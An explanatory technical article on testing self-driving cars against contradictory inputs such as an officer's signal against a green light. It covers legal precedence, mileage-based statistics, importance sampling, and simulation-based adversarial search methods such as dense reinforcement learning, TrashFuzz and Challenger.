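# Testing autonomous vehicles against contradictory inputs: adversarial simulation, real-world validation and benchmark design

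## Contradictory inputs and how a self-driving car handles them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. Those conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather, form its operational design domain. The inputs to an ADS usually agree. For example, the camera and the map both place a stop line at the junction, and the signal above it is red. Inputs are contradictory when two or more cues, present together, imply incompatible facts or actions.

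A car may approach a junction on a green light while a police officer at the roadside raises one arm to hold traffic back so that a fire engine can cross. Human drivers learn to stop despite the green light. An automated driving system (ADS) stops only if several components all work correctly. At least one robotaxi has had a collision at a junction where an officer was controlling traffic.

### Where a contradiction arises and where the system settles it

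The traditional design is a chain of modules. Cameras record colour and shape, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Sensor fusion combines these data into one estimate of the scene. A stored map adds lane boundaries and stop lines, and shows which signal governs which lane. A prediction module forecasts where other road users will go, and the planner chooses the car's path and speed. Some robotaxi operators add remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre looks at the car's camera images and answers a question or suggests a route when the planner is stuck.

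In the officer's case, the camera detects a green lamp and the map assigns that lamp to the car's lane. Sensor fusion detects a person at the roadside. Unless some component also recognises the uniform and the raised arm, the planner receives only a green light and a stationary pedestrian outside the lane. These inputs don't conflict, so the car drives on. If the officer stands in the lane, the car stops, but it would have stopped for anybody, so the stop is poor evidence that the system recognises officers.

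Disagreements between sensors normally end earlier, in fusion. A textbook method weights each estimate by its precision. For two distance estimates x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

This works when both sensors measure the same object with some noise. But suppose the camera places an obstacle at 60 m and the radar places one at 30 m, each with a standard deviation of 5 m. The formula gives 45 m, where neither sensor detected anything. Fusion software therefore needs to check whether noise could explain the gap. Here the difference has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25), about 7 m, so a gap of 30 m is more than four standard deviations. The software then has to treat the readings as two obstacles or reject one of them. If it passes on only the result, the planner receives no indication that the sensors disagreed.

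A newer design replaces much of this chain. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, describe a shift from modular pipelines to end-to-end systems, which handle perception, reasoning and the choice of action jointly. Some of these build on vision-language models, neural networks that take images and text and produce text; vision-language-action models also output driving actions. A single network may have no designated component that ranks an officer's directions above a traffic signal. If it has learned that ranking, the ranking is stored somewhere in its weights. An engineer testing a modular system can inspect the output of sensor fusion and the input to the planner. With a single network, the engineer has to rely mostly on the car's behaviour, sometimes with a written explanation that may not match the cause.

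Where a test feeds in its data also matters. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested four open-source autopilots and found accidents, software failures and traffic violations. Their simulator gives each autopilot a "vista", the scene after perception has interpreted the sensor data. This suits their study of how a car moves from cautious approach to crossing or merging. But because a vista is already a single agreed scene, a test that starts there cannot contain a disagreement between camera and lidar.

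### Five kinds of contradiction

| Cues in conflict | Example | Usual type |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor against sensor | The camera detects a pedestrian, who is a picture on the back of a van; lidar measures a flat panel | Fact |
| Sensor against map | The map shows an open lane; the camera and lidar detect cones across it | Fact |
| Sign, signal or marking against another | A stop sign stands at a junction where the signal is green | Norm |
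| A person's direction against a signal or sign | An officer raises an arm while the signal is green | Norm |
| An instruction against the scene | A passenger asks to get out where a sign forbids stopping; a remote operator reports a clear road while lidar detects an obstacle | Either |

In a conflict of fact, one cue is false, such as the apparent pedestrian on the back of the van. More evidence helps, whether from another sensor, another angle or another second of watching. In a conflict of norm, both cues are real and one outranks the other. Better sensors help an ADS notice the officer, but once it has recognised both the officer and the green light, it needs a ranking to decide which to follow, and more sensing can't supply one.

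The two types often occur together. A stop sign at a working traffic signal may be valid, left over from roadworks or a prank. A man in a high-visibility vest may be a police officer, a road worker or a bystander, and which norm applies depends on who he is.

*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about traffic rules, formally defines conflicts between rules. It labels each rule permissive, obligatory or forbidden, and counts two rules about the same action as a conflict only when one requires the action and the other forbids it. By that definition, an officer stopping cars at a green light does not create a conflict, because the light only permits cars to go and a car that stops breaks neither rule. The case is still a contradictory input in the wider sense, since the two cues, each taken alone, would lead to opposite actions. The definition does cover an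 officer waving cars through a red light, because the light forbids what the officer orders.

This asymmetry is easy to miss. A car that stops whenever it is uncertain passes every test in which an officer raises an arm to stop it at a green light, but fails whenever an officer beckons it through a red light. A tester who uses only the first case cannot tell whether an ADS is following the officer's signal or just stopping because it is uncertain.

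Instructions that contradict the scene have become a more pressing concern as cars begin to use language models. In the *GEODRIVE-BENCH* experiments, Ma and colleagues gave vision-language models a traffic rule along with images of a road. The models answered better when given the right rule but sharply worse when given a mismatched one. The researchers take this as a sign that the models treat a supplied rule as authoritative without checking it against the scene. The experiments used multiple-choice questions about pictures, so they do not show how a car would respond to a mistaken remote operator, though the same weakness would matter there.

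Any of the five kinds of contradiction can be accidental or deliberate. *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), from California's transport department, Caltrans, lists the location, condition, uniformity and consistent use of signs among the factors that affect how well driving automation systems read them. Wear, glare and outdated maps can all cause accidental contradictions. People can create deliberate ones by altering a sign, shining a light into a sensor, or putting on a vest and directing traffic. The scene can look the same either way, but accidents and attacks follow different statistical patterns. Engineers can, in principle, use driving records to estimate how often accidental conflicts occur, whereas an attacker chooses the place and moment, repeats whatever worked, and may target two sensors at once.

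### The legal order of precedence

The law already provides much of the ranking for conflicts of norm. Article 5 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention, requires road users to follow signs, signals and markings even where these appear to contradict other traffic regulations, and gives light signals precedence over signs that regulate priority. Article 6 places authorised officials who are directing traffic above signs, signals, markings and regulations. The Swedish driving-theory site ikorkort.nu teaches the same order and explains that if an officer signals a driver to keep going, the driver should go, even against a red light or a stop sign.

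Article 6 also recommends meanings for the officer's gestures. An arm raised upright means stop, except for drivers who can no longer stop safely enough and drivers already on the intersection. The right response to the gesture therefore depends on the car's position and speed.

In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD, 2023) sets the national standard for signs, signals and markings but leaves the duty to obey them to state statute. California's *Vehicle Code section 21462*, as published by Public.Law, requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, or unless they must depart from it to avoid a collision or in another emergency. FindLaw lists the same text as current on January 1, 2026.

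Some inputs that seem contradictory are consistent under the traffic rules. In the federal manual's text on signals, which Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals* reproduces, a circular green is a permission that lane-use signs, turn prohibitions, lane markings and other devices can modify, so a no-left-turn sign beside a green light does not contradict it. The driver must also yield to pedestrians and vehicles lawfully in the way.

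The American approach has been to keep stop signs and green lights from appearing together. Older manual wording, in a copy from the City of Lawrence (2006), bars stop signs at working signals, with limited exceptions, because of the potential for "conflicting commands". The Vienna Convention instead specifies which one the driver should follow. A ban on stop signs at signals does little to help a car that encounters a temporary one that a road crew forgot to remove.

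These texts were written for human drivers, and they have begun to change. Article 8 of the convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. According to the United Nations treaty record, a new Article 34 bis on automated driving was accepted in January 2022. FHWA's manual now includes driving automation systems among the operators for whom traffic control devices can be intended.

The law is much less clear about flaggers, the workers who control traffic at roadworks. Under FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), a flagger stops traffic by holding the STOP face of a paddle toward road users with the arm extended and raising the palm of the free hand above shoulder level. The chapter on flaggers does not specify whether the paddle or a working signal takes precedence. A rule of the Washington State Legislature (2011) forbids flagger directions that conflict with the signal display and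 requires the crew to shut the signal down or set it to flash, except in emergencies. It does not cover what a driver should do when the crew has left the signal running. California's phrase "police or traffic officer" does not by itself settle whether a flagger counts, while ikorkort.nu includes road workers with a red flag among the people who may direct traffic in Sweden. Other statutes may answer the question state by state, and a tester has to look them up before marking any response as wrong. Anyone writing an answer key for a benchmark that ranks traffic rules faces the same problem.

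A bystander who waves cars around a crash has an even weaker claim to be obeyed. *Chapter 10.08* of one Californian municipal code restricts who may direct traffic. Yet the bystander may be the only person who can see that the road ahead is blocked. It seems sensible for an ADS to treat the wave as evidence about the road, not as an order. The conflict between norms then becomes a factual question about whether the road is blocked.

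### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and levels of scenario

An open-loop test compares a system's outputs with recorded driving, without letting those outputs change what happens next. In the officer's case, an engineer replays a recording in which a human driver stopped and checks whether the system also proposes to stop. If it proposes to drive on, the car in the recording still slows down and the officer doesn't step back or shout, because the recording is fixed. Open-loop tests are cheap and use real images, but they cannot show whether a bad first decision would have led to a collision or a late recovery.

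In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change the scene it has to handle next. In each cycle, the simulator that Li and colleagues used gives each autopilot its current view, lets it compute a new speed and position over a fixed interval, and updates the state of all the vehicles. Such a test can show the effects of hesitation. A car that brakes for the officer, creeps forward and then proceeds on the green light can give a correct answer in many single frames and still enter the junction. However, a closed-loop test also requires a model of how the officer behaves when the car does not stop.

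Both types of test need scenarios, which are scripted or generated traffic situations in which the vehicle under test must act. Engineers specify them at three levels. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. For example, the vehicle approaches a junction on green, and an officer at the roadside raises an arm to stop it. A logical scenario turns the description into variables with ranges. The vehicle might approach at 30 to 60 km/h and be 15 to 100 m from the stop line when the officer raises an arm, and the officer might stand 1 to 5 m from the lane. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each variable, such as 50 km/h, 60 m and 2 m, and a simulator or a track crew can run a scenario only at this level.

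The correct answer can change within a single logical scenario. A car's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with an illustrative reaction time of 0.5 s, the car needs about 31 m to stop with firm braking at 4 m/s² and about 19 m with emergency braking at 8 m/s². If the arm goes up when the car is 60 m away, the car should stop. If the car is only 15 m away, it cannot stop in time, and the Vienna Convention exempts it from stopping. Between 19 and 31 m, the correct answer depends on what "sufficient safety" means when another car is close behind.

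Li and colleagues require every test case to start from a state in which at least one safe control policy exists. The officer's case also needs to start from a state in which the car can legally comply with the officer's signal. Otherwise, a program that searches the ranges above for failures to stop will find them at 15 m, where no driver could have obeyed.

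## Why road miles alone cannot test rare contradictions

The most direct way to test an ADS is to drive it on public roads and count its failures, but contradictory scenes rarely occur there. Testers don't have to guess what these scenes look like, because they encounter real ones in the same proportions that the car will meet in service. However, a car may drive for weeks without meeting an officer who overrides a signal, and if it handles most officers correctly, a tester may wait years to see it fail.

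### How many clean miles it takes

Suppose a car fails at an average rate of r per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). A tester who has seen no failures can reject the rate r at 95% confidence if a car that bad would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r.

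Ruling out a failure rate of one per million miles takes about three million miles without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this bound to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the bound is 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

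Even then, the fleet would have shown only that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, and only if nobody had died. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take more than 11 billion. More common outcomes need far less driving. A fleet could show that its rate of reported crashes is no higher than the human rate by driving 1.6 million miles without one.

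### The bound applied to a contradiction

Suppose a car meets an officer whose directions contradict a green light once per 10,000 miles, and it responds wrongly once per 1,000 such encounters. That is one failure per 10 million miles. A tester would need about 30 million miles without such a failure to reject a rate that high.

In those 30 million miles, the car meets about 3,000 officers. Only these encounters count as evidence, so a tester who can stage them on a track or in a simulator still needs 3,000 but can skip the miles between them.

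The saving depends on the staged encounters resembling those on the road. Suppose the crew always puts its officer in clear view, while on the road one officer in ten stands partly behind a van, and the car fails with one in 50 of those. The car may pass all 3,000 staged tests, which seems to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, even though its real rate is at least one in 500. Three thousand runs with one actor at one junction are also not 3,000 independent samples of officers, and a simulator that replays an identical scene may return an identical result.

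Road encounters avoid these problems, but testers can't choose the mix. Suppose only one conflicting officer in 20 beckons cars through a red light (another assumed number), which is the case a merely cautious car gets wrong. Then 30 million miles contain about 150 such encounters, and a clean record on all of them rules out a failure rate of 2% but nothing lower. A tester could record many encounters overall and still know little about this case.

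A road tester also has to notice the failures. People generally report a death, but they may not report a car that drives past an officer's raised hand and hits nothing. Before anyone can say that 30 million miles passed without a failure, someone has to find the encounters with contradictory inputs in the driving logs and judge how the car responded to each one.

### What fleets have driven so far

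At least one company can now drive the 275 million miles that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. At that pace, just under 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

| Goal | Miles | Time at Waymo's spring 2026 pace |
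|---|---|---|
| Reject one failure per 10 million miles (the assumed officer case) | 30 million, all clean | 8 weeks |
| Reject the US death rate | 275 million, no deaths | 16 months |
| Reject the same failure rate per encounter when encounters are 100 times rarer | 3 billion, all clean | 15 years |
| Estimate a death rate at the US level to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 43 years |
| Show a death rate 20% below the human one | 11.3 billion | 56 years |

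Mileage on this scale is enough to draw conclusions about common outcomes. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77 that is adjusted for where its cars drive. The company considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths and does not report them as a separate category.

The injury figures are good evidence about overall safety but weak evidence about how the cars handle contradictions. At the assumed encounter rate, the cars would meet about 27,000 officers giving conflicting directions in 271 million miles. If they mishandled one encounter in 100, ten times the rate in the worked example, they would make about 270 mistakes. If one mistake in 50 injured somebody, about five of the roughly 180 injury crashes expected at Waymo's rate would come from this fault, too few for the average to reveal it.

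Most developers have far less driving to draw on. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) gives the combined total for all holders of testing permits in the year to November 2025. The count excludes simulation, private roads, other states and driving under deployment permits. If one unchanged system had driven all 9 million miles without a failure, those miles would have ruled out a failure rate of one per 3 million miles, or one per 300 officers on the assumed numbers. But the total combines miles from several companies with different systems.

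California has required these companies to report disengagements, when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. A takeover prevents the outcome testers want to observe, so someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done. The DMV has proposed replacing these reports with a system that would collect other records, including police notices for traffic violations and cases where a driverless car becomes immobilised. Those records would come closer to showing when a car responds wrongly to a police officer, but only if the police issue a notice or the car gets stuck.

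Timing is another difficulty. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that accurate measurement might be impossible until a great many driverless cars were on the road. Waymo's experience supports this, since the company accumulated its miles while its cars were in service, exposing people to whatever risk remained.

### Why a software update weakens earlier miles

The bound assumes that the rate r stays constant over the n miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who describes this assumption as invariance in the system and in how people use it. Developers break the assumption every time they change the software.

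Suppose a car has driven 27 million miles without a failure on one software version and 3 million on the next. If the update didn't change how the car responds to officers, all 30 million miles count as evidence about that response. If it did, only the last 3 million count, and they rule out a failure rate of one per million miles, a limit ten times weaker than the full 30 million would give. The mileage total is the same either way, so a tester needs other evidence to tell which case applies, such as a comparison of the two versions on the same staged encounters. Updates can also introduce faults, as one robotaxi update did in the response to stopped school buses.

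Waymo pools its software releases in the published crash comparison because splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but the company relies on a separate evaluation before deployment to assess the safety of a new release. Assuming a release every six weeks, each version would drive about 23 million miles even at Waymo's pace, short of the 30 million in the officer example.

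### Importance sampling

If dangerous encounters carry most of the information, a tester can run more of them and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that scenario x occurs on the road and q(x) the probability that the tester picks it. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car failed in test i and 0 if it did not. The ratio p/q is the weight. A scenario that the tester runs 50 times too often gets a weight of 1/50.

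Suppose that 1% of officers whose directions conflict with other traffic controls are partly hidden. The car fails in 10% of encounters with hidden officers and never fails when the officer is in plain view, so its true failure rate is one in 1,000. A tester who runs 1,000 encounters in their natural proportions expects ten hidden officers and one failure, but could easily see no failures or three. A second tester makes half of the 1,000 encounters hidden and corrects for this by giving each hidden case a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each plain one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car fails 50 times, always with hidden officers, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or one in 1,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, compared with 100% for the first tester. The first tester would need about 53 times as many encounters to match that precision.

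Because plain encounters carry so much weight, one failure among the 500 tested with an officer would add 1.98/1,000 to the estimate and nearly triple it.

An error in p is more serious. If 5% of real officers are partly hidden, the correct weight is 0.1 and the true failure rate is one in 200. A tester who assumes 1% will still report one in 1,000, and more tests will only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number. In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues distinguish sampling error, which more simulation runs reduce, from modelling error, which only a more accurate model of traffic reduces.

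Omissions have the same effect. The estimate is unbiased only if q is above zero for every scenario that can occur and in which the car can fail. If the tester never stages a flagger, the sum leaves out failures with flaggers. If the traffic model gives flaggers a probability of zero, those failures get a weight of zero, however often the car hits a flagger. Programs that only search for failures avoid this problem because they need no weights, but they do not estimate how often a failure will happen.

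### The dense reinforcement learning study

The weights are easy to calculate when there are only two classes of officer. But in real traffic, x includes every move by every nearby vehicle, many times a second, and the weight is a product of ratios over all those moves. If a tester makes all the vehicles a little more aggressive all the time, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless.

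*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is the main demonstration of a way around this. The researchers kept nearly all the background traffic natural, using models built from recorded driving. At selected moments, one vehicle might make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and based the reward on the variance of the final estimate. The network therefore learned to make the estimate precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

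Ordinary reinforcement learning fails here because almost all of the training data is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning discards moments with no near-term prospect of a crash and joins the rest together. In a preliminary highway experiment, where the only aim was to make the car crash, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

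In their main simulated test, on a two-lane highway driven in 400 m stretches, Feng and colleagues compared their method with plain simulation of natural traffic. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, natural traffic needed 190 million tests and their method needed about 91,000, some 2,100 times fewer. On the other highway layouts and a German roundabout, the reduction ranged from about 940-fold to 2,400-fold. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the adversarial traffic as in the natural traffic, but the weights corrected for this, so the two crash-rate estimates agreed. An alternative training scheme underestimated the crash rate, which would have made the car look safer than it was.

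The researchers then tested a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware on two test tracks in Michigan. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator synchronised with the car's movements. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Natural traffic would have required 20 million or more tests, which is the basis for the claimed speed-up of around 100,000 times.

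The track runs show that the method can work with a physical car. They do not test whether the traffic model is accurate, because the same kind of model supplied both the virtual vehicles and the weights. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because the expected value equals that of simulated natural traffic. If that simulation misrepresents real traffic, the estimates will contain the same error, even though the method produces them faster.

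*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continues this line of work by applying dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt. Adaptation is desirable because different driving systems fail in different places, and an environment tuned to one system's weaknesses can waste tests on another. Feng and colleagues tried a second simulated driving model without retraining and still found a saving of about 1,000-fold, but two models are a small sample.

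For contradictory inputs, the larger gap is that the 2023 study by Feng and colleagues mainly varied moving objects and road geometry. These are two of the six layers in the scheme they cite for describing a scenario. Most conflicts between cues arise in the other layers, which include signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, and digital information such as maps. The researchers suggest extending the method to those layers by collecting large amounts of natural driving data.

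Road miles are well suited to estimating how often a car meets a conflicting officer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, an estimate to within 20% takes about 96 encounters, or roughly a million miles at the assumed rate. That is a thirtieth of the mileage needed to bound the failures. The count also remains valid after a software update, because it describes the road and not the car, but it covers only accidental conflicts, not deliberate ones.

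## Searching for failures in simulation

A search program can automatically choose which encounters to run in a simulator. It runs one version of a scenario, measures how close the car came to failing, changes the scenario and runs it again. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) distinguish this method from having experts write scenarios and from extracting scenarios from recorded driving. A search produces a list of failures but usually not a failure rate.

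### The search as an optimisation problem

Let x be a concrete scenario, F the driving system and g(F, x) a score that rises as the run gets closer to a failure. The program looks for

x* = argmax g(F, x), subject to x being realistic and solvable.

In Ding and colleagues' slightly different formulation, the tester adjusts a probability distribution over scenarios to maximise the expected score. This produces a generator of many dangerous scenarios instead of a single worst one. Their formula has no explicit constraints, but they require scenarios to be physically possible. Without that requirement the task is trivial, because a scenario in which a pedestrian materialises one metre in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h will get a top score against any driving system.

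If the program scores a run 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash, nearly every early run scores 0, and the scores don't show which changes bring the car closer to a crash. Testers therefore use graded scores, commonly time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car at 50 km/h is 12 m behind one at 36 km/h, the gap closes at 3.9 m/s and the time to collision is 3.1 seconds. A change that cuts this to 2 seconds is progress, even if neither run ends in a crash.

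Time to collision doesn't help in the officer's case, because a car that drives past the officer's raised arm into an empty junction may never come near anything. The tester needs the distance to a rule violation, which engineers compute from rules written in a formal notation called signal temporal logic. If the rule is that speed must always stay below 100 km/h and the car peaks at 90 km/h, the distance is 10 km/h. If the distance is zero or less, the car has broken the rule. For an officer's stop signal, the distance could be the number of metres between the stopped car and the stop line, counted as negative if the car ends up past the line.

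One step of a search on the officer scenario might go like this (the responses are invented). The car approaches at 50 km/h, the officer raises an arm when it is 60 m from the line, and the officer stands 2 m from the lane. The car stops 6 m short of the line. The program then changes each variable in turn by a tenth of its range and reruns the scenario:

| Change | Margin before the line |
|---|---|
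| None | 6 m |
| Speed 50 → 53 km/h | 5.5 m |
| Distance 60 → 51.5 m | 5 m |
| Officer 2 → 2.4 m from the lane | 4 m |

Moving the officer has the largest effect, reducing the margin by 2 m for each tenth of the range. If the trend continues, the margin will reach zero when the officer is 3.2 m from the lane. The program tests 3.6 m, and the car stops 2 m past the line. The program has found a failure in five runs, whereas a full sweep of ten values per variable would take 1,000.

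The failure is also solvable, because the car had 60 m to stop and firm braking takes about 31 m. The tester limits the search to such cases by adding the constraint d ≥ vt + v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the line when the arm goes up and the right-hand side is the stopping distance.

Following the slope can also lead the program away from a failure. Suppose the car also fails to detect officers who stand 1 m from the lane beside a lamp post. The program above moves the officer outwards and never tries that position, so testers run such searches from several starting points.

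### Parameter sweeps and SafeBench

In the simplest method, an engineer writes a scenario, lists the values each variable can take and runs every combination, without using feedback from earlier runs. This works for three variables but becomes impractical for ten. However, it is easy to understand and doesn't depend on choosing a good score.

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared a sweep over a grid of parameters with three more elaborate methods on a common platform built on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It used eight situations that precede crashes from a list by the US road safety agency, such as an obstacle in the road or another car running a red light, with ten routes for each. One of the three methods used reinforcement learning to choose a cyclist's starting position. Another adjusted the paths of nearby cars by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical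 estimate of the score for untried scenarios and tests the promising ones. The third used particle swarm search, in which many candidate scenarios move towards the best one found so far.

The particle swarm method caused crashes most often, in 73% of its scenarios, compared with 67% for the sweep, but the sweep's scenarios transferred best to other driving programs. The researchers ran all 3,140 scenarios on four programs trained by reinforcement learning and kept those that made at least two of them crash. They kept 86% of the sweep's scenarios and 82% of the particle swarm's, possibly because the sweep wasn't optimised against any one program and so its scenarios weren't tailored to that program's peculiarities.

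The 2,352 remaining scenarios became the benchmark, and the four drivers crashed in 60% to 83% of them. These rates are high largely because of how the scenarios were selected. Each had already made at least two of the same four drivers crash, so the average crash rate, which was 75%, couldn't have been below 50% if the runs repeated exactly. Comparing the drivers is more useful. Three of them had nearly equal overall scores in ordinary traffic, from 0.82 to 0.83 on a scale where higher is better. In the selected scenarios, one of the three scored 0.62 and the other two about 0.5, so a test in ordinary traffic would not have revealed a real difference.

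Keeping only scenarios in which several drivers fail is a reasonable way to avoid tuning the scenarios to one driver. But it worsens the problem of unavoidable crashes, which always pass this selection because every driver fails in them.

### Fuzzing with ordinary roadside objects

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many mutated inputs until it fails. Many fuzzers for driving systems use a genetic algorithm. LawBreaker, for example, searches for traffic violations. It starts with 30 scenarios, keeps those that come closest to a violation, combines them, and mutates the behaviour of the other vehicles and pedestrians. It repeats this for 20 generations, or 620 simulations in all.

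*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TrashFuzz, a tool that changes the placement of bins, benches, trees and hydrants beside a simulated road while leaving the traffic unchanged. It does not paint patterns on the objects or give them odd shapes. To keep the scenes realistic, the researchers turned guidelines from Singapore's government and three waste companies into 12 formal rules. For example, a tree must stand at least 3 m from a lamp post, and bins must be at least half a metre apart and leave the footpath usable. With one object, 56% of random placements satisfied all the rules, but with seven objects only 1.6% did. TrashFuzz checks each mutated layout against the rules and discards invalid ones before simulating them.

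TrashFuzz tested version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. Sun and colleagues split 24 testable requirements of Chinese traffic law into 82 violation goals, each a distinct way of breaking one requirement. The search starts from a random valid layout, moves or changes each object in turn, and measures how the distance to each remaining goal changes, much as in the officer example. Once Apollo has met a goal, TrashFuzz removes it from the list so that the search can't use its remaining budget to repeat the same violation.

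Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws, one more than LawBreaker could make it break by moving traffic. In most cases Apollo hesitated or failed to proceed. It mistook some bins for pedestrians and waited for them to move, and it could mistake two bins close together for a vehicle.

The most serious failure involved traffic lights. Sun and colleagues found that a few objects at particular positions along the route overloaded Apollo's traffic-light recognition component, although the camera images looked normal. In one form of the fault, the component reported green regardless of the actual colour. The planner receives only the reported colour, so with the junction clear, it drove the car through a red light. The distance to the red-light rule fell below zero, and the tool recorded a violation. In another form, the component reported red or yellow, and the car waited indefinitely at a light that was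 not red.

This chain shows why a rule-based score helps. The planner does nothing wrong given its input, and the fault need not cause a collision. A tester who watched only for crashes would have missed it unless another car happened to be crossing.

Some of the 15 laws may be ones that Apollo breaks even on an empty roadside, since it met 7 of the 82 violation goals on average with no objects placed, against about 20 with seven objects. The 15 laws also don't necessarily represent 15 faults, because one stuck traffic-light component can violate the rules on green, yellow and red lights. Removing finished goals prevents duplicate violations, but one bug can still appear under several laws. To count bugs, an engineer has to trace each failure back to the component that caused it.

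An overload might also depend on the computer running the test. The researchers ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines, kept the average delay below a tenth of a second and reproduced each problem at least three times, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out such effects. They did not run the full search on another driving system, but when they placed objects at random in front of Autoware, another open-source system, in the CARLA simulator, it also misclassified some of them. This suggests that misclassification may be a general weakness, but the evidence for the green-light fault comes from one version of Apollo.

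### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, a method first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, chooses a disturbance at every time step, whereas TrashFuzz fixes its scene before the run starts. A disturbance might be a pedestrian speeding up slightly or a position reading that is off by half a metre. A reinforcement-learning program picks the disturbances and receives a reward when the car fails. If the run ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty that grows with how far the car was from failing. The logarithm of each disturbance's probability is also added to the reward, so unlikely disturbances lower the total.

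Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most likely path to a failure. Suppose a car misses an officer's signal if one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 occurs, or if three occur that each have a probability of 1 in 100. The single disturbance lowers the reward by ln(1,000), about 6.9. The three together lower it by about 13.8, because their joint probability is one in a million if they are independent. The program therefore learns to use the single disturbance, which shows the engineer the weakness that is more likely to cause a failure.

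Adaptive stress testing has a different aim from Feng and colleagues' dense reinforcement learning, which uses dangerous traffic to estimate a crash rate. It penalizes unlikely behavior rather than forbidding it, which partly answers the complaint about implausible drivers. A pedestrian who behaves absurdly for ten seconds can still cause a failure, but the search ranks any more ordinary route to the same crash higher. The penalties are only as good as the probability model behind them, and nobody has good figures for how often an officer's gesture is ambiguous.

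### Gradients, learned traffic and diffusion models

Reinforcement learning finds useful disturbances by trial and error. If the simulator's equations are differentiable, a program can instead use their gradients to calculate which small change in another car's steering or acceleration would bring it closer to the vehicle under test. KING (2022) did this with a simple model of how vehicles move. STRIVE (2022) searched inside a learned traffic model that represents recorded traffic as a short list of numbers. Because the search changes those numbers and not the paths themselves, the cars still move roughly as real ones do. STRIVE then looked for a path that would have avoided the crash, and set aside scenarios for which it found none.

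*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to search for paths that bring another vehicle close to the one under test. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. This one was trained on recorded driving paths, so it produces paths that a human driver might take. Challenger starts with a recorded street scene, picks a background vehicle and samples a batch of possible paths for it. A physical model simulates how that vehicle would actually move. The program then scores each path, rewarding it for passing close to the vehicle under test and penalizing it for leaving the road or hitting anything. It keeps the better paths, adds some noise, lets the diffusion model smooth them out and repeats the process. Only the final path goes to a second model, which renders the view from six cameras. Producing one scene takes about 14 minutes on four graphics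 processors, nearly half of it for rendering.

The rendered images make it possible to test end-to-end systems, which need camera input. The researchers generated 156 scenes and ran four such systems on them:

| System | Collision rate in the original scenes | In Challenger's scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 1.67% |

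Artificial images alone might have caused the increase, so the researchers re-rendered the original scenes without an adversary. Collision rates hardly changed (0.32% for UniAD), so the adversary's path is the likely cause. Scenes that made one system fail also made another fail in 45% to 85% of cases, depending on the pair, so the failures are not all specific to one system.

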